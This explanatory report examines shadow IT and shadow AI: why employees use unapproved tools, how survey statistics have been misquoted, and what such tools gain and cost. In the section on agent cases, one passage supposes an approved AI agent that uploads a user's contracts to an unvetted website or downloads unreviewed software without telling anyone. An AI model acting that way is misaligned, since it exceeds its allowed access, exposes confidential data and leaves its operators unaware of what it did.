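# Shadow IT: why employees use unapproved tools, and what happens when organizations ban, tolerate or adopt them

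## What shadow IT is and how common it is

Shadow IT is any software, hardware or online service that people use for work without the approval of their organization's IT department, and usually without its knowledge. Examples include a sales team keeping its client files in one member's personal cloud account, an accountant running the monthly figures through a home-made database, and an engineer pasting a customer's error log into a public chatbot. These people rarely mean harm, and the tool may work well. But because the IT department has not approved it, nobody there backs up the files, checks who can read them, or closes the account when its owner leaves the company.

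### Covert and overt systems

Klotz, Kopper and colleagues (2019) reviewed 107 publications in *Causing factors, outcomes, and governance of Shadow IT and business-managed IT* and described shadow IT as technology that a business unit buys, builds or runs covertly. The unit can be anything from one employee to a whole division. If it acts with the IT department's knowledge and agreement, the result is business-managed IT, and the unit and the department may split the work. For example, a sales team's secret cloud account would become business-managed IT if the team told the IT department about it and the department agreed to let the team run it, even if the account itself stayed the same.

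The distinction matters in practice because an organization can make decisions only about systems it knows of. Klotz and colleagues list general measures against hidden systems: writing policies, training staff, monitoring the network and closing the gaps in the official software. Once the organization learns of a system, it can also decide whether to shut it down or keep it, and who should look after it.

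"Covert" here means hidden from the IT department, though the team's own manager often knows. *Shadow IT* (Raković, Sakal and colleagues, 2020), a review of 77 papers, cites research in which such systems usually had local approval that conflicted with official IT policy.

The same review also collects older terms. A workaround means using a system for something its designers did not intend, or getting the task done by another method. A shadow system is one that a user chooses to run alongside or instead of the mandatory system. A feral system is anything, often a spreadsheet, that people use instead of the central software their organization requires. Raković and colleagues conclude that these terms all name one phenomenon, while Kopper and Westner (2016), in *Towards a Taxonomy for Shadow IT*, distinguish six concepts. Workarounds, at least, deserve a separate term, because a clerk who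 types delivery notes into the fax-number field of an approved program has worked around it without bringing in an unapproved tool.

### From spreadsheets to agents

The practice is about as old as office computing. At Bank of America, employees began buying personal computers in late 1981 and charged them as office supplies because the data-processing budget did not provide for them. The purchasing department noticed in the summer of 1982, and the bank then set aside a budget for small computers and standardized on the IBM PC. When wireless networking arrived, office workers brought in their own access points and hid them under desks, according to Cisco's *Shadow IT Rampant Pervasive and Explosive*. Spreadsheets are still the tool that users most often build for themselves.

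Cloud services removed the need for equipment and for most of the skill that shadow IT once required. Signing up for an online file store takes only an email address, which is much easier than building a spreadsheet model. Employees began using chatbots as well after ChatGPT was released in late 2022, and the term "shadow AI" emerged for shadow IT in which the unapproved tool is an AI system.

The newest form of shadow IT is the AI agent, software in which a language model repeatedly chooses actions and carries them out through tools such as a command line or a web browser. Canale and Soulis (2026), in *Detecting Shadow AI*, point out that employees used the first chatbots in a browser, where network controls could monitor the traffic, whereas many agents run on the employee's own machine with the employee's own privileges. They cite a vendor's measurements of nearly 10,000 developer environments.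 Half of the developers (50.8%) had installed at least one server for the Model Context Protocol, a standard for connecting agents to outside tools, and some of those servers were missing from the central inventory. Canale and Soulis also argue that agents will make shadow IT grow faster because they leave behind new scripts and automations. They support this argument with a mathematical model and don't claim to have measured the effect.

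### The 80 percent figure

According to a widely repeated statistic, 80% of employees use software their IT department has not approved. Klotz and colleagues give the figure in their introduction and credit it to Kopper, a co-author of their paper, but the matching entry in their reference list is a trade article by M. Segal. The figure doesn't fit Kopper's *Perceptions of IT Managers on Shadow IT* (2017) either, because that study consists of 16 interviews with IT managers.

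The 80% figure probably comes from a survey by the consultancy Frost & Sullivan, sponsored by the security company McAfee. Hormazd Romer, a marketing director at the software vendor Accellion, described the result as originally reported: 80% of respondents, who were IT managers and managers of business departments, admitted using non-approved online applications for their work. By January 2014, Cole (2014) was attributing the figure to "knowledge workers" in *Shadow IT*. Cisco's *The Shadow IT Dilemma* attributes it to "end users", and Klotz and colleagues attribute it to employees.

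So the four-fifths figure stayed the same while the group it was said to describe grew. Managers choose and buy software as part of their jobs, so their answers are weak evidence about a warehouse clerk or a nurse. A more informative result from the same survey is that respondents estimated the average company used around 20 online applications, more than seven of them without approval. That is a little over a third of the software, a much less dramatic figure than four-fifths of the staff.

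### What IT chiefs know

Klotz and colleagues also write in their systematic review that chief information officers (CIOs), the heads of IT, "vastly" underestimate the extent of shadow IT. They took this claim from a news story about a study by the network equipment maker Cisco. The story also appeared on TechCentral.ie as *CIOs vastly underestimate extent of shadow IT* (2015). Canale and Soulis repeat the claim in 2026 as if it were the review's own conclusion.

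Cisco's *Shadow IT and the CIO Dilemma* compared IT departments' estimates of how many cloud services their companies used with network data. The departments estimated 51 on average, and the data showed 730. The data came from large customers in the United States, Europe, Canada and Australia between January 2013 and July 2015. By the end of 2015, Cisco's figures had risen to 91 services estimated and 1,220 found.

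Traffic data doesn't depend on employees admitting what they use, but Cisco was selling the service that did the counting. Constellation Research's *Cisco Targets Shadow IT with Cloud Consumption As a Service* notes that the company polled IT chiefs and tracked activity on devices it had sold to its customers, and that some observers thought the totals looked high. Companies that buy a detection service presumably already suspect that their employees use unapproved tools, so they may not be typical. A count of services also doesn't measure how many people use them or how risky they are. A site that one employee opened twice may count as much as one where a whole department stores its contracts. Even if the true count were only half of Cisco's 730, the IT departments' estimate would still have been too low by a factor of seven. IT departments probably did underestimate the number of services,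 though the size of the error is much less certain.

Academic measurement without a product attached is scarcer and narrower. van Acken (2024) surveyed 450 employees and interviewed 32, all within one large company.

### Surveys of AI at work

The evidence on shadow AI is more recent and somewhat better. The largest study, *Trust, attitudes and use of artificial intelligence* (Gillespie, Lockey and colleagues, 2025), surveyed 48,340 people in 47 countries, 32,352 of them in work, between November 2024 and mid-January 2025. The accounting and consulting firm KPMG funded it together with the University of Melbourne, whose researchers ran it independently.

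The best-documented survey of 2026 is PagerDuty's *66% of Office Professionals Have Used AI Tools or Services at Work* (2026). PagerDuty, which sells software to IT departments, hired the polling firm Wakefield Research to survey 1,250 office workers in April 2026. All worked outside IT and technology roles, at companies with at least $500 million in annual revenue, in the United States, the United Kingdom, Japan or Australia. Upwork, a marketplace for freelance labor, reported on a survey of 2,400 US workers from March and April 2026. Canale and Soulis also quote a 2024 study of 31,000 people by Microsoft and LinkedIn, both of which sell AI products.

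The results run from 31% to 78%, and the wording explains much of the spread.

| Source | Who the percentage describes | What they reported | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gillespie and colleagues | Employees who use AI at work | Using AI against policies or guidelines "sometimes" or more often | 31% |
| Gillespie and colleagues | The same | The same, including "rarely" | 44% |
| Upwork | US full-time employees | Using unapproved AI tools | 55% |
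| Gillespie and colleagues | Employees who use AI at work | Using AI tools without knowing whether the employer allows it | 56% |
| PagerDuty | Office workers who have used AI for work | Using AI tools they believed company policy did not allow | 66% |
| Gillespie and colleagues | Employees who use AI at work | Using free, publicly available AI tools | 70% |
| Microsoft and LinkedIn, quoted by Canale and Soulis | AI users | Bringing their own AI tools to work | 78% |

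Four of the rows come from the same respondents, and their figures range from 31% to 70% depending on the question, without contradicting each other. Someone whose employer has no AI policy can use a free chatbot every day without breaking a rule, which puts that person in the 70% but not the 44%. The 44% also includes people who used an approved tool in a forbidden way, for example by entering confidential data. Under this report's definition, the free chatbot is shadow AI if nobody approved it, but the misuse of an approved tool is not. No row in the table matches that definition exactly, though Upwork's wording comes closest.

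Who is counted matters nearly as much. PagerDuty's title refers to office professionals, but the 66% covers only those who have ever used AI for work. In Gillespie and colleagues' survey, 27% of employees never use AI on purpose. If the 44% applies to the other 73%, roughly a third of all employees have broken an AI policy at least once. The 44% from the winter of 2024–25 and the 66% from April 2026 also can't be read as a trend, because the second survey used a different question and covered large companies in four rich countries.

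Published survey figures may be too low or too high. People underreport what might get them into trouble, and Gillespie and colleagues warn that their own figures may be too low for that reason, even though the survey was anonymous. Survey sponsors that sell a remedy, on the other hand, have reason to publicize the most alarming number available. The data allow only a rough estimate, but I think about half of the people who use AI at work have gone beyond what their employer approved, and a smaller share do so regularly.

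Interviews with managers gave similar results. For *From Frontier to Shadow AI* (2026), Baruwal Chhetri, Tariq and colleagues at Australia's national science agency, CSIRO, interviewed leaders at 27 operators of energy, water and communications networks between December 2025 and April 2026. Leaders at 26 of these tightly regulated organizations described shadow AI as common. The other organization had blocked unapproved AI tools early and comprehensively. One interviewee put usage at "close to 80 or 90% of people", but this is a manager's guess and does not belong in the table above.

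### Ban, toleration and formal adoption

Organizations respond to shadow IT in three main ways. A ban is a rule against a tool or a class of tools, whether or not the organization also blocks them technically. Toleration means leaving unapproved use alone, either with no rule or with a rule that nobody enforces. Formal adoption means openly managing the unapproved tool or an official substitute for it, as Bank of America did with its personal computers. The IT department need not take over the adopted tool, since business-managed IT is one form of adoption.

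Whether an organization bans or tolerates a tool depends on what it enforces, not on its written policy. A company that forbids chatbots in its handbook but never acts on the rule is tolerating them, while a company that disciplines employees for using them has a ban, even if it installs no filter. Many organizations combine responses, adopting one chatbot and prohibiting the rest.

Employees' accounts give a rough idea of how often each response occurs. In a survey by Gillespie and colleagues, 6% of employees said their organization banned generative AI, which produces text or images, and 41% said it had a policy or guidance on using it. Another 34% said their organization had neither a ban nor guidance, and 19% did not know. Outright bans therefore seem rare and having no policy seems common, although the survey doesn't show which written policies organizations enforce. Policies seem more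 common at large companies, as 86% of PagerDuty's respondents believed their employer had policies for AI tools.

### Two cases involving agents

AI agents add a role beyond those of the employee and the IT department: the operator, the person or organization that deploys an agent and sets what it may do. In a company this is often the employer, but an employee who privately installs an agent and gives it access to work files is also an operator.

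Discussions of shadow AI easily confuse two situations. In the first, an employee installs an agent that the company never approved. This differs from using a personal cloud account mainly in how much the software can do by itself. In the second, the company has approved the agent, but the agent uses a tool or service that the company has not approved. For example, an employee might ask an approved agent to convert a batch of contracts to another format. The agent finds no converter on the machine, so it uploads the contracts to a free website or downloads a program that nobody has reviewed. The employee did not choose the website or program and may never learn that the agent used it.

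The surveys above covered people's own behavior, so they don't estimate how often approved agents do this. The Australian interviews don't provide an estimate either. Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues found people typing into public chatbots, but no evidence of unsanctioned agent use. The two situations can also occur together, when an employee installs an agent without permission and the agent then installs more tools itself.

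## Why employees use unapproved tools

Employees who use unapproved tools usually want to do their jobs better or faster. *Justifying Shadow IT Usage* (Haag and Eckhardt, 2015) defines the practice as deliberately departing from the organization's IT rules to improve performance at work, without meaning to harm the organization. This definition fits an accountant who builds their own database, but it doesn't explain why a colleague with the same official software never built one. It also excludes employees who don't know that a rule exists.

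### Causes named in the research

Klotz and colleagues sorted the causes named in the 107 publications they reviewed into three groups. Enablers make it possible to use an unapproved tool, motivators make it attractive, and missing barriers leave nothing to prevent it.

| Group | Theme | Share of publications |
|---|---|---|
| Enablers | Technology that is easy to get and use | 21% |
| | Employees with IT skills | 17% |
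| Motivators | Poor alignment between the IT department and business units | 41% |
| | Shortcomings of official systems | 41% |
| | Employees' motivation and the behavior of their peers | 30% |
| | Slow IT departments | 21% |
| | Expected savings | 19% |
| | Uncertain business conditions | 10% |
| | Too little skill or staff in the IT department | 7% |
| | Business units' loss of power | 4% |
| Missing barriers | Absent or weak restrictions | 12% |
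| | Employees' lack of awareness | 8% |

Poor alignment means the IT department and the people it serves don't understand each other. IT staff may know too little about the work or demand extensive documentation even for a small pilot. After enough bad experiences, a business unit loses trust in the IT department.

Official systems fall short when they are too rigid for the task or contain wrong data. Several publications single out enterprise resource planning (ERP) systems, the central software companies use to manage orders, stock and accounts. Introducing an ERP system can also take control of a process away from the department that used to run it. A private spreadsheet gives staff some of that control back, which is what the last motivator refers to.

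The percentages show how many publications mention a theme, not how strong a cause it is. A decisive cause that researchers had overlooked would score zero. The percentages also depend on what researchers choose to study. Motivators were discussed in 77% of the publications up to 2015 and 62% of those from 2016 onward, when more researchers were writing about governance, so the drop is not evidence that employees' motives changed. Only 16 of the 107 publications used a purely quantitative design, and 22 had no empirical data. The table therefore works better as a list of possible causes than as a ranking.

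Employees give similar reasons themselves, but some also mention habit. For *Who is the IT Department Anyway* (2024), van Acken, Jansen and colleagues interviewed 32 people at a large professional services company in the Netherlands. Ten said they needed a function that the approved software lacked, and four said a client's project required the tool. Five described getting around an obstacle, for example by using a phone to open a website that the work laptop blocked. Eight said they were used to the tool, which is not a separate theme in the table above. A few mentioned time pressure, cost or a language barrier.

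### The wait for approval

An employee can often start using an outside tool the same day, while official approval may take months. A simple inequality describes the choice between starting now and waiting. The employee adopts the tool if

*g* × *w* > *s* + *p* × *F*

*g* is the number of hours the tool saves each week and *w* is the number of weeks until approval, so the left side is the time saved during the wait. On the right, *s* is the number of hours it takes to set up the tool, *p* is the chance that the organization detects and punishes its use during the wait, and *F* is the penalty, measured in the hours the employee would work to avoid it.

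Suppose, using invented numbers, that a tool saves an employee 3 hours a week, takes 2 hours to set up and would take 12 weeks to get approved. Using it without approval carries a 5% chance of a penalty equivalent to 80 hours. Over the 12 weeks, the employee would save 3 × 12 = 36 hours and expect to lose 2 + 0.05 × 80 = 6 hours, so the employee adopts the tool without waiting for approval.

To prevent this by detection alone, the organization would have to raise the chance of a penalty from 5% to 42.5%, where the expected loss also reaches 36 hours. If it left the chance at 5%, it would have to raise the penalty to the equivalent of 680 hours, or 17 full working weeks.

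Shortening the wait has a much larger effect. If approval takes one week, the gain is only 3 hours against a loss of 6, so the employee is better off waiting. The break-even point is two weeks. Quick approval also makes detection more effective, because with a one-week wait even a 1.25% chance of the same penalty cancels the gain.

The penalty term comes from deterrence theory, in which people weigh the likelihood and severity of punishment (Vance, Siponen and Straub, 2020, *Effects of Sanctions, Moral Beliefs, and Neutralization on Information Security Policy Violations*). How quickly the punishment follows is a third factor, but researchers have studied it less.

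Penalties can also be informal. *Shadow IT Use, Outcome Effects, and Subjective Performance Evaluation* (Wood, 2017) reports an experiment in which participants were less likely to award an employee a bonus if the employee had used shadow IT, even when the results were good. An employee who expects a good result to excuse the tool may therefore be underestimating *F*.

Surveys suggest that employees give more weight to the gain than to the risk. Haag and Eckhardt (2014) summarize two of these surveys in *Sensitizing Employees' Corporate IS Security Risk Perception*. Hu and colleagues found that among 207 Chinese employees, the expected benefits of breaking a security rule outweighed the expected bad outcomes. Guo and colleagues found that an advantage in job performance was one of the main predictors of violations, along with workgroup norms, whether the act suited the person's self-image,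 and how much risk the person thought it posed to the organization.

The inequality includes harm to the organization only if the employee expects to be punished for it. A leak of client data could cost the company far more than the 36 hours the employee saved, but that risk wouldn't change the employee's calculation if they expected no punishment.

The inequality also assumes that approval will come. Employees at the Dutch company could submit a tool to an online service desk, which checked things like the tool's licenses and vendor, but they rarely did. One consultant told van Acken and colleagues that approaching the IT department meant entering "a negotiation you need to win". For someone who expects to lose that negotiation, *w* is the whole time the tool would have been useful, which may be years.

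### Neutralization

Some people who would gain from breaking a rule still don't, because they would feel guilty. A neutralization is a justification that removes the guilt. The sociologists Gresham Sykes and David Matza introduced the idea in 1957 to explain juvenile delinquency. They argued that young offenders mostly accepted society's rules but told themselves in advance why a rule did not apply this time. A justification invented afterwards cannot have caused the act. According to Haag and Eckhardt, the evidence on whether justifications came first was mixed until Morris and Copes followed adolescents over time and found that they did.

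Siponen and Vance (2010) brought neutralization theory into research on information security and tested it alongside deterrence. Respondents read a short story about an employee who breaks a security rule. In one version, a manager copies the customer database to an unencrypted USB drive to work on it while traveling. In the others, an employee leaves a workstation logged in for colleagues or shares a password. Respondents estimated how likely they were to do the same and rated their agreement with statements expressing six kinds of justification.

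The last column of the table gives the correlation between accepting a justification and intending to break the rule, where 0 means no linear relationship and 1 a perfect one.

| Technique | The justification in plain words | Correlation with intention |
|---|---|---|
| Appeal to higher loyalties | I had to get the job done | 0.66 |
| Defense of necessity | The deadline left me no choice | 0.57 |
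| Metaphor of the ledger | My good work makes up for it | 0.55 |
| Denial of injury | Nobody got hurt | 0.53 |
| Condemnation of the condemners | The rule is unreasonable | 0.45 |
| Denial of responsibility | Nobody made the rule clear to me | 0.34 |

All six correlations are stronger than the −0.28 for expected formal punishment. But they probably exaggerate the influence of the justifications, because a person who agrees that it is all right to break a security policy to get a job done has nearly stated an intention to do so. Siponen and Vance ran several tests for distortion from asking about both in one survey and reported no problem, but such tests can't remove an overlap in meaning. The six techniques also correlate with one another, at 0.50 to 0.77, so people who accept one tend to accept the rest, and the order in the table may not mean much. Only one of the three stories, the one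 about the USB drive, is close to shadow IT.

In *A new perspective on neutralization and deterrence*, Silic, Barlow and Back (2017) surveyed employees of four organizations about shadow IT and examined actual use as well as intentions. Most work in this field covers only intentions. For example, Vance's dissertation, *Why do employees violate IS security policies?* (2010), used surveys of 1,423 professionals at seven organizations to identify factors that predict what people intend to do.

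Silic and his co-authors found that the metaphor of the ledger, the idea that good behavior earns someone the right to break a rule, predicted both the intention to use shadow IT and its actual use. For example, an engineer who works late every week and follows every other rule may feel entitled to use one forbidden app. They also found that neutralization and deterrence influenced employees' shame.

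The ledger doesn't matter for every kind of violation. In Barlow and colleagues' study of password sharing, which Haag and Eckhardt summarize, the defense of necessity had a significant effect, but the ledger and the denial of injury did not. One possible explanation is that people share passwords in an emergency, when a colleague needs a file and its owner is away. Someone who uses the same unapproved tool every week can't easily claim an emergency, but can point to a long record of good work.

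Justifications also affect how colleagues judge the practice. In *The Acceptance of Justifications among Shadow IT Users and Nonusers*, Haag, Eckhardt and Schwarz (2019) compared how the two groups reacted to justifications when official IT was holding people back. The groups differed in how far they accepted the justifications. Users' acceptance depended on whether they thought other people were breaking the rules too, while nonusers accepted a colleague's justification if they expected the unapproved tool to bring benefits.

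This difference suggests how shadow IT could spread through a team. The first user's good results make the others tolerant of it, and once several people use unapproved tools, each can justify it by pointing to the others. This sequence is a guess, because Haag and her co-authors compared groups and did not follow a team over time.

### People who do not know the rule

Neutralization can explain violations only by people who know they are breaking a rule. In their review, Klotz and colleagues report as a finding that 80% of employees who violate IT standards do not know they are doing so. The figure comes from a remark by one team leader in the automotive industry, quoted in *Why don't you stick to them?* (Dittes, Urbach and colleagues, 2015), which is based on interviews with 21 IT professionals and other experts, 12 of them at one German carmaker. Dittes and colleagues quote the remark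 only to show that some violations are unintentional, and they did not measure the share. The remark also concerned IT standards in general, a much broader category than rules against unapproved tools.

Better evidence comes from the Dutch company, though the sample is small. Van Acken and colleagues interviewed 32 people there, of whom 17 were unfamiliar with the policy on outside tools and only six could define shadow IT. Yet the company covers its acceptable-use policy in the training for new employees, and 21 of the 32 considered themselves reasonably or well informed. Some of those who did not know the policy cited their security courses as proof that they did. One thought the policy was something like "just use your common sense". So ignorance of the rules is probably common even where the employer teaches them, but nobody has shown that it accounts for four violations in five.

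Employees may not know of a rule against unapproved tools because their organization has none. In one study that Klotz and colleagues cite, four of nine organizations had no IT policy that would cover shadow IT.

Someone who doesn't know the rule expects no penalty, so only the set-up effort counts against the tool in the inequality. With the numbers used earlier, the total against it falls from 6 hours to 2. If approval takes 12 weeks, the gain is 36 hours, so employees adopt the tool whether or not they know the rule. If approval takes one week, the gain is only 3 hours, so employees adopt the tool if they don't know the rule and wait if they do. Teaching people the rules should therefore work best where they can get a quick answer.

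Knowing the risks doesn't always stop employees from using unapproved tools either. In the same interviews, 23 of the 32 people mentioned data leaks. The researchers found cautious attitudes in 23 people and attitudes favoring risk in 22, so at least 13 must have expressed both. One admitted to having a good idea of the right behavior but not always following it.

An employee who suspects that a tool is forbidden can also avoid looking up the rule, to keep the excuse of not knowing it. "I wasn't sure what the policy was" is one of the justifications that Siponen and Vance tested, under denial of responsibility. Asking people in a survey whether they know the policy can't distinguish this employee from one who never thought about it.

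### Unapproved AI

The same causes appear in recent accounts of shadow AI, with a few differences. Canadian HR Reporter's *Why do employees keep turning to shadow AI?* (2026) cites a survey by the office-technology company Ricoh in which 45% of workers said they used non-approved AI tools at least monthly to get work done quickly. In the same survey, 53% said they used such tools because the approved ones created extra work and friction.

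The article calls speed the most common reason even though 53% is the larger number, so the two percentages may describe different groups of respondents. Ricoh also has a commercial interest in the subject. It is safer to conclude that speed and friction are both common reasons than to rank them.

The two reasons are closely related, since an approved tool that causes extra work makes the outside tool faster by comparison. In the same survey, 81% of decision-makers said their organization had invested in new technology faster than employees could adapt to it. An employee may therefore have an approved AI tool and still not know how to use it well.

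Emmanuelle Vaast, dean of the management faculty at McGill University, told Canadian HR Reporter that many employees are comfortable with chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini because they use them in daily life. For these employees the set-up effort *s* is close to zero, since they already have an account and know how the tool works. Vaast also said that IT departments tend to focus on security when they approve tools and cannot always anticipate what employees need. Klotz and colleagues found this same poor alignment in the older literature.

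Vaast added that an employee who works faster with AI may create more work for others, who have to check or rework the output. The *g* in the inequality counts only the hours the user saves. If AI helps someone write a report three hours faster, but a colleague spends four hours correcting it, the team loses an hour even though the user still saves three.

Uncertainty about the rules seems to matter more for AI than for most other software. The survey by Gillespie and colleagues found that many employees use AI at work without knowing whether their employer allows it. Because they see no clear rule against using a chatbot, they don't need courage or a justification to use one.

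### Would better official tools remove the motive?

Klotz and colleagues recommend closing gaps in official tools, reasoning that employees use outside tools because the official ones are inadequate. They also quote a laboratory finding that points the other way. *Are Shadow System Users the Better IS Users?* (Haag, Eckhardt and Bozoyan, 2015) compared people who used other systems besides or instead of a mandatory one with people who did not. The two groups rated the mandatory system equally useful, but the shadow users had more intrinsic motivation, meaning interest in the task itself, and more easily accepted neutralizations, or justifications for breaking rules. Haag and her co-authors concluded that tailoring the mandatory system would probably not stop people from using shadow systems.

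The finding is a good reason to doubt that shadow users are simply the employees who dislike the official software. But the conclusion about improvements goes beyond the evidence. The comparison found that opinions of the mandatory system did not distinguish users from nonusers, which doesn't show what either group would have done with a better system.

An employee's decision to use an unapproved tool depends on how it compares with the official one, so rating the official tool alone isn't enough to predict it. Suppose two employees both rate the official tool seven out of ten, but only one knows of an outside tool that deserves a nine. Only that employee gains by switching, and the gain would disappear if the company improved its tool to a nine.

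Shadow users may also have rated the mandatory system more highly than it deserved on its own. Haag and colleagues found that using shadow systems improved the mandatory system's functionality, so some users may have credited it with what their own additions did.

Still, some employees use unapproved tools even when the official ones are good. The Dutch company provided well-supported cloud storage, yet van Acken and colleagues found that employees also used outside services such as Google Drive, Dropbox and WeTransfer for work. The researchers suggest that employees carried over habits from their private lives. Inertia can also keep employees using an unapproved tool after the original reason for it has gone. In *Critical impact of organizational and individual inertia in explaining non-compliant security behavior*, employees' inertia contributed to their intention to keep using shadow IT.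 An official tool that arrives late therefore has to be good enough to justify the trouble of switching.

Judging by the reasons employees gave in the Dutch interviews, better tools could remove the motive for the ten people who needed a missing function. They would do less for the eight who acted out of habit, and little for the four whose clients required a particular program.

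## What unapproved tools gain and what they cost

Research suggests that unapproved tools often improve people's work. The damage they do is harder to measure, because most uses cause no visible harm and a few cause a great deal.

### The laboratory experiment

The most direct evidence on performance comes from the laboratory experiment by Haag and colleagues. Shadow users performed significantly better than the other participants, both in what they produced (task output) and in how they worked (task behavior).

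In the same year, Haag and Eckhardt published a plan for an experiment on shadow IT, which may be the same one. In the plan, undergraduates sit alone at a PC with open internet access and have to send several files to an email address within a time limit. They receive an approved webmail system, but one file exceeds its attachment limit, so the approved method will fail. Students who complete the task enter a lottery.

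The researchers record students' screens and count any use of an unapproved tool as shadow IT, so they don't depend on students admitting what they did. They explicitly ban some students, chosen at random, from using downloads, private USB sticks, phones, other email programs and cloud services. The rest receive only strict instructions for doing the task.

In a test like this, an outside tool does cause success, but only because the researchers made the official tool fail. The result would not show how often official tools fail in a real office.

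When the official system can do the job, better performance by shadow users doesn't prove that the unapproved tool helped. People choose whether to use one, and their skill and motivation may affect that choice. The shadow users' greater interest in the task could have improved their work with any tool.

This effect can be large. Suppose 40 keen participants would each score 80 points with any tool, and 60 others would each score 60. If 30 of the keen participants and 10 of the others use an outside tool, the users average 75 points and the nonusers about 63. The users are about 12 points ahead even though the tool didn't change anyone's score.

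Researchers could avoid this problem by randomly assigning the outside tool. The random ban in Haag and Eckhardt's plan could serve a similar purpose. If fewer students under the ban used outside tools, and students under the ban also performed worse, the lower use of those tools would be the likely reason, unless the ban affected performance in some other way, such as by making students nervous.

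### Productivity and innovation at work

Outside tools seem most useful to people who are stuck. *Deviant Affordances*, which combines interviews with experiments, examines things a technology allows employees to do but company policy forbids. In its account, employees experience tension, then perceive a deadlock, then use the forbidden tool. The perceived deadlock pushes them toward solutions that also serve the organization. The reported benefits include better performance of assigned tasks, more innovation, and better "contextual" performance, which usually means things like helping colleagues.

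An outside file-transfer service solves a real problem for an employee whose email program rejects a large file an hour before a deadline. The Dutch employees who used such services out of habit probably gained much less, because their company already provided good cloud storage, but they put the company's files at the same risk.

Webfuse, a shadow system at a university, is a well-studied case of innovation. *Shadow Systems* (Behrens, 2009) describes it from an ethnographic study, which closely observed how people used it. Webfuse duplicated data and functions of the university's official systems, but it was also a source of creativity and new ideas. Behrens argues that some shadow systems help users cope effectively and efficiently with the deficiencies of official ones.

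*Influence of Shadow IT on Innovation in Organizations* (2016) reaches a similar conclusion, based partly on a Twitter focus group with 65 IT professionals. The focus group is weaker evidence than Behrens's observations because it collected opinions from people who chose to take part. People also remember successful inventions more easily than the many private spreadsheets that led to nothing.

The wider literature is limited in a related way, because 56 of the 107 publications that Klotz and colleagues reviewed used case interviews. Interviews are a good way to learn what benefits an unapproved tool can bring, but not how often it brings them.

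### Security and privacy

Unapproved tools create security risks mainly because nobody responsible for security looks after them. According to *Shadow IT in Higher Education* (2021), they bypass security and maintenance procedures, reduce privacy and make backups harder. A breach at a university could expose unpublished research, donors' financial details and medical information about students and staff.

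The same paper cites a survey of 3,000 IT managers in 23 countries by the security company Symantec. A quarter of them knew of accounts compromised because of shadow IT. That makes such incidents fairly common across organizations, but the survey doesn't measure the risk of any one tool, because a manager who knew of one compromised account in ten years counts the same as one who dealt with a case every month.

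The Australian infrastructure operators show how a risk can grow without an incident. Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues found no major incidents there, even though shadow AI was common and some of its users were administrators with elevated permissions. They identified three ways in which it weakened security:

- Data leaves the organization's protected systems, for example when someone pastes an internal document into a public chatbot.
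- Software gains AI features that nobody has assessed for risk.
- Work happens without a record, so investigators can't reconstruct it later.

One interviewee admitted using shadow AI to prepare a technical report. If a chatbot introduced an error into such a report, the company might never find out where it came from. The absence of known incidents is only mildly reassuring, because the interviewees could not report incidents their organizations had missed.

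### Conflicting data, duplicate spending and dependence on one person

Unapproved tools can also cause harm without an attacker. When a system like Webfuse copies official data, the copy can soon differ from the original. Suppose a student withdraws from a course and the registry updates the official record, but a department's private copy still lists the student as enrolled. Two employees can then give different answers about whether the student is enrolled, each with a record to support it.

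Duplicate systems also cost money. Suppose three departments each pay $12,000 a year for the same survey software, when a company-wide license would cost $20,000. Together they waste $16,000 a year, but nobody can see that from one department's budget. The purchases may not even appear as software, just as Bank of America's first personal computers appeared in its accounts as office supplies.

An organization often doesn't notice its dependence on one employee until that person leaves. An accountant who built a database for the monthly figures may be the only one who knows that a certain column must be corrected by hand every March. A successor can run the database for months before noticing that the totals are wrong, and the IT department can't help much because it has never seen the system.

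Organizations can often fix these problems once they know about the system. *A multiple case study on the nature and management of shadow information technology* covers three companies, which rebuilt the system or moved part of the work to the IT department in 62% of cases.

### The price of a breach

IBM's *Cost of a Data Breach Report 2025* estimated the cost of shadow AI. The Ponemon Institute, a research firm, conducted 3,470 interviews at 600 organizations that had suffered a data breach between March 2024 and February 2025. IBM, which sells security products, sponsored the study and analyzed the results.

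The study defines shadow AI as AI used without the employer's approval or oversight. It counts any event that potentially puts confidential records at risk as a breach, even without proof that anyone stole them. The cost of a breach includes detection, notification, response and lost business, and the estimate of lost business is partly extrapolated.

IBM published two different figures for the extra cost of shadow AI:

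| Groups compared | Average cost of a breach | Difference |
|---|---|---|
| Organizations with high use of shadow AI, against those with low use or none | $4.74 million against $4.07 million | $670,000 |
| Breaches that involved shadow AI, against all breaches | $4.63 million against $4.44 million | about $200,000 |

The $670,000 is the difference in breach costs between organizations that use more shadow AI and those that use less, whether or not shadow AI caused the breaches. An IBM web article, *2025 Cost of a Data Breach Report* (2025), confusingly describes it as an addition to the global average, which would bring the cost to $5.11 million, well above the $4.74 million in the report itself.

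IBM's averages also imply that roughly half of the organizations were in the high-use group, but only 20% of all organizations reported a security incident involving shadow AI. So most high-use organizations reported no such incident, and their higher costs must have come largely from other breaches.

The 20% is the share of organizations that reported a security incident "involving" shadow AI, and another 11% were unsure whether they had had one. A press release from IBM (2025) described these as breaches "due to" shadow AI, which is a stronger claim. If an attacker steals a password through a fake email and then finds customer files in an unapproved chatbot account, the breach involves shadow AI, but the attacker got in through the email.

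Both cost differences are correlations, and other differences between the groups, such as location, could explain them. Breaches in the United States cost an average of $10.22 million, while IBM's figures imply an average of about $3.7 million elsewhere. If US organizations made up 15% of the high-use group and 5% of the other group, the gap would be about $650,000 even if shadow AI had no effect.

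A shortage of security staff could have a similar effect. Organizations with a severe shortage had breach costs $1.57 million higher than the rest, and they may also be worse at controlling which tools employees use. Causation could instead run the other way, because a costly breach leads to a thorough investigation, which is likely to uncover more unapproved tools.

Shadow AI could still plausibly add to the cost of a breach, because a company can't quickly secure an account it doesn't know exists. Breaches involving shadow AI took 247 days to identify and contain, six days longer than average. They also exposed customers' personal data more often, in 65% of cases compared with 53% overall. The $200,000 figure is the better starting point for estimating the effect on cost, because it at least covers breaches that involved shadow AI.

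IBM also writes that ungoverned AI systems are more likely to be breached. Its study can't show this, because every organization in it had suffered a breach, so there were no unbreached organizations to compare them with.

The 2026 edition of IBM's report covers 602 organizations breached between March 2025 and February 2026. The share of security incidents involving shadow AI more than doubled to 43%, and the average cost of those breaches rose, according to Cybersecurity Dive's *As data breaches grow costlier, ungoverned AI creates new risks*. But the global average cost of all breaches also rose, up 12% from the year before to $4.99 million (IBM, 2026). The increase to 43% probably reflects wider use of AI at work, although better detection and a different sample of organizations may also have contributed.

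### Health care

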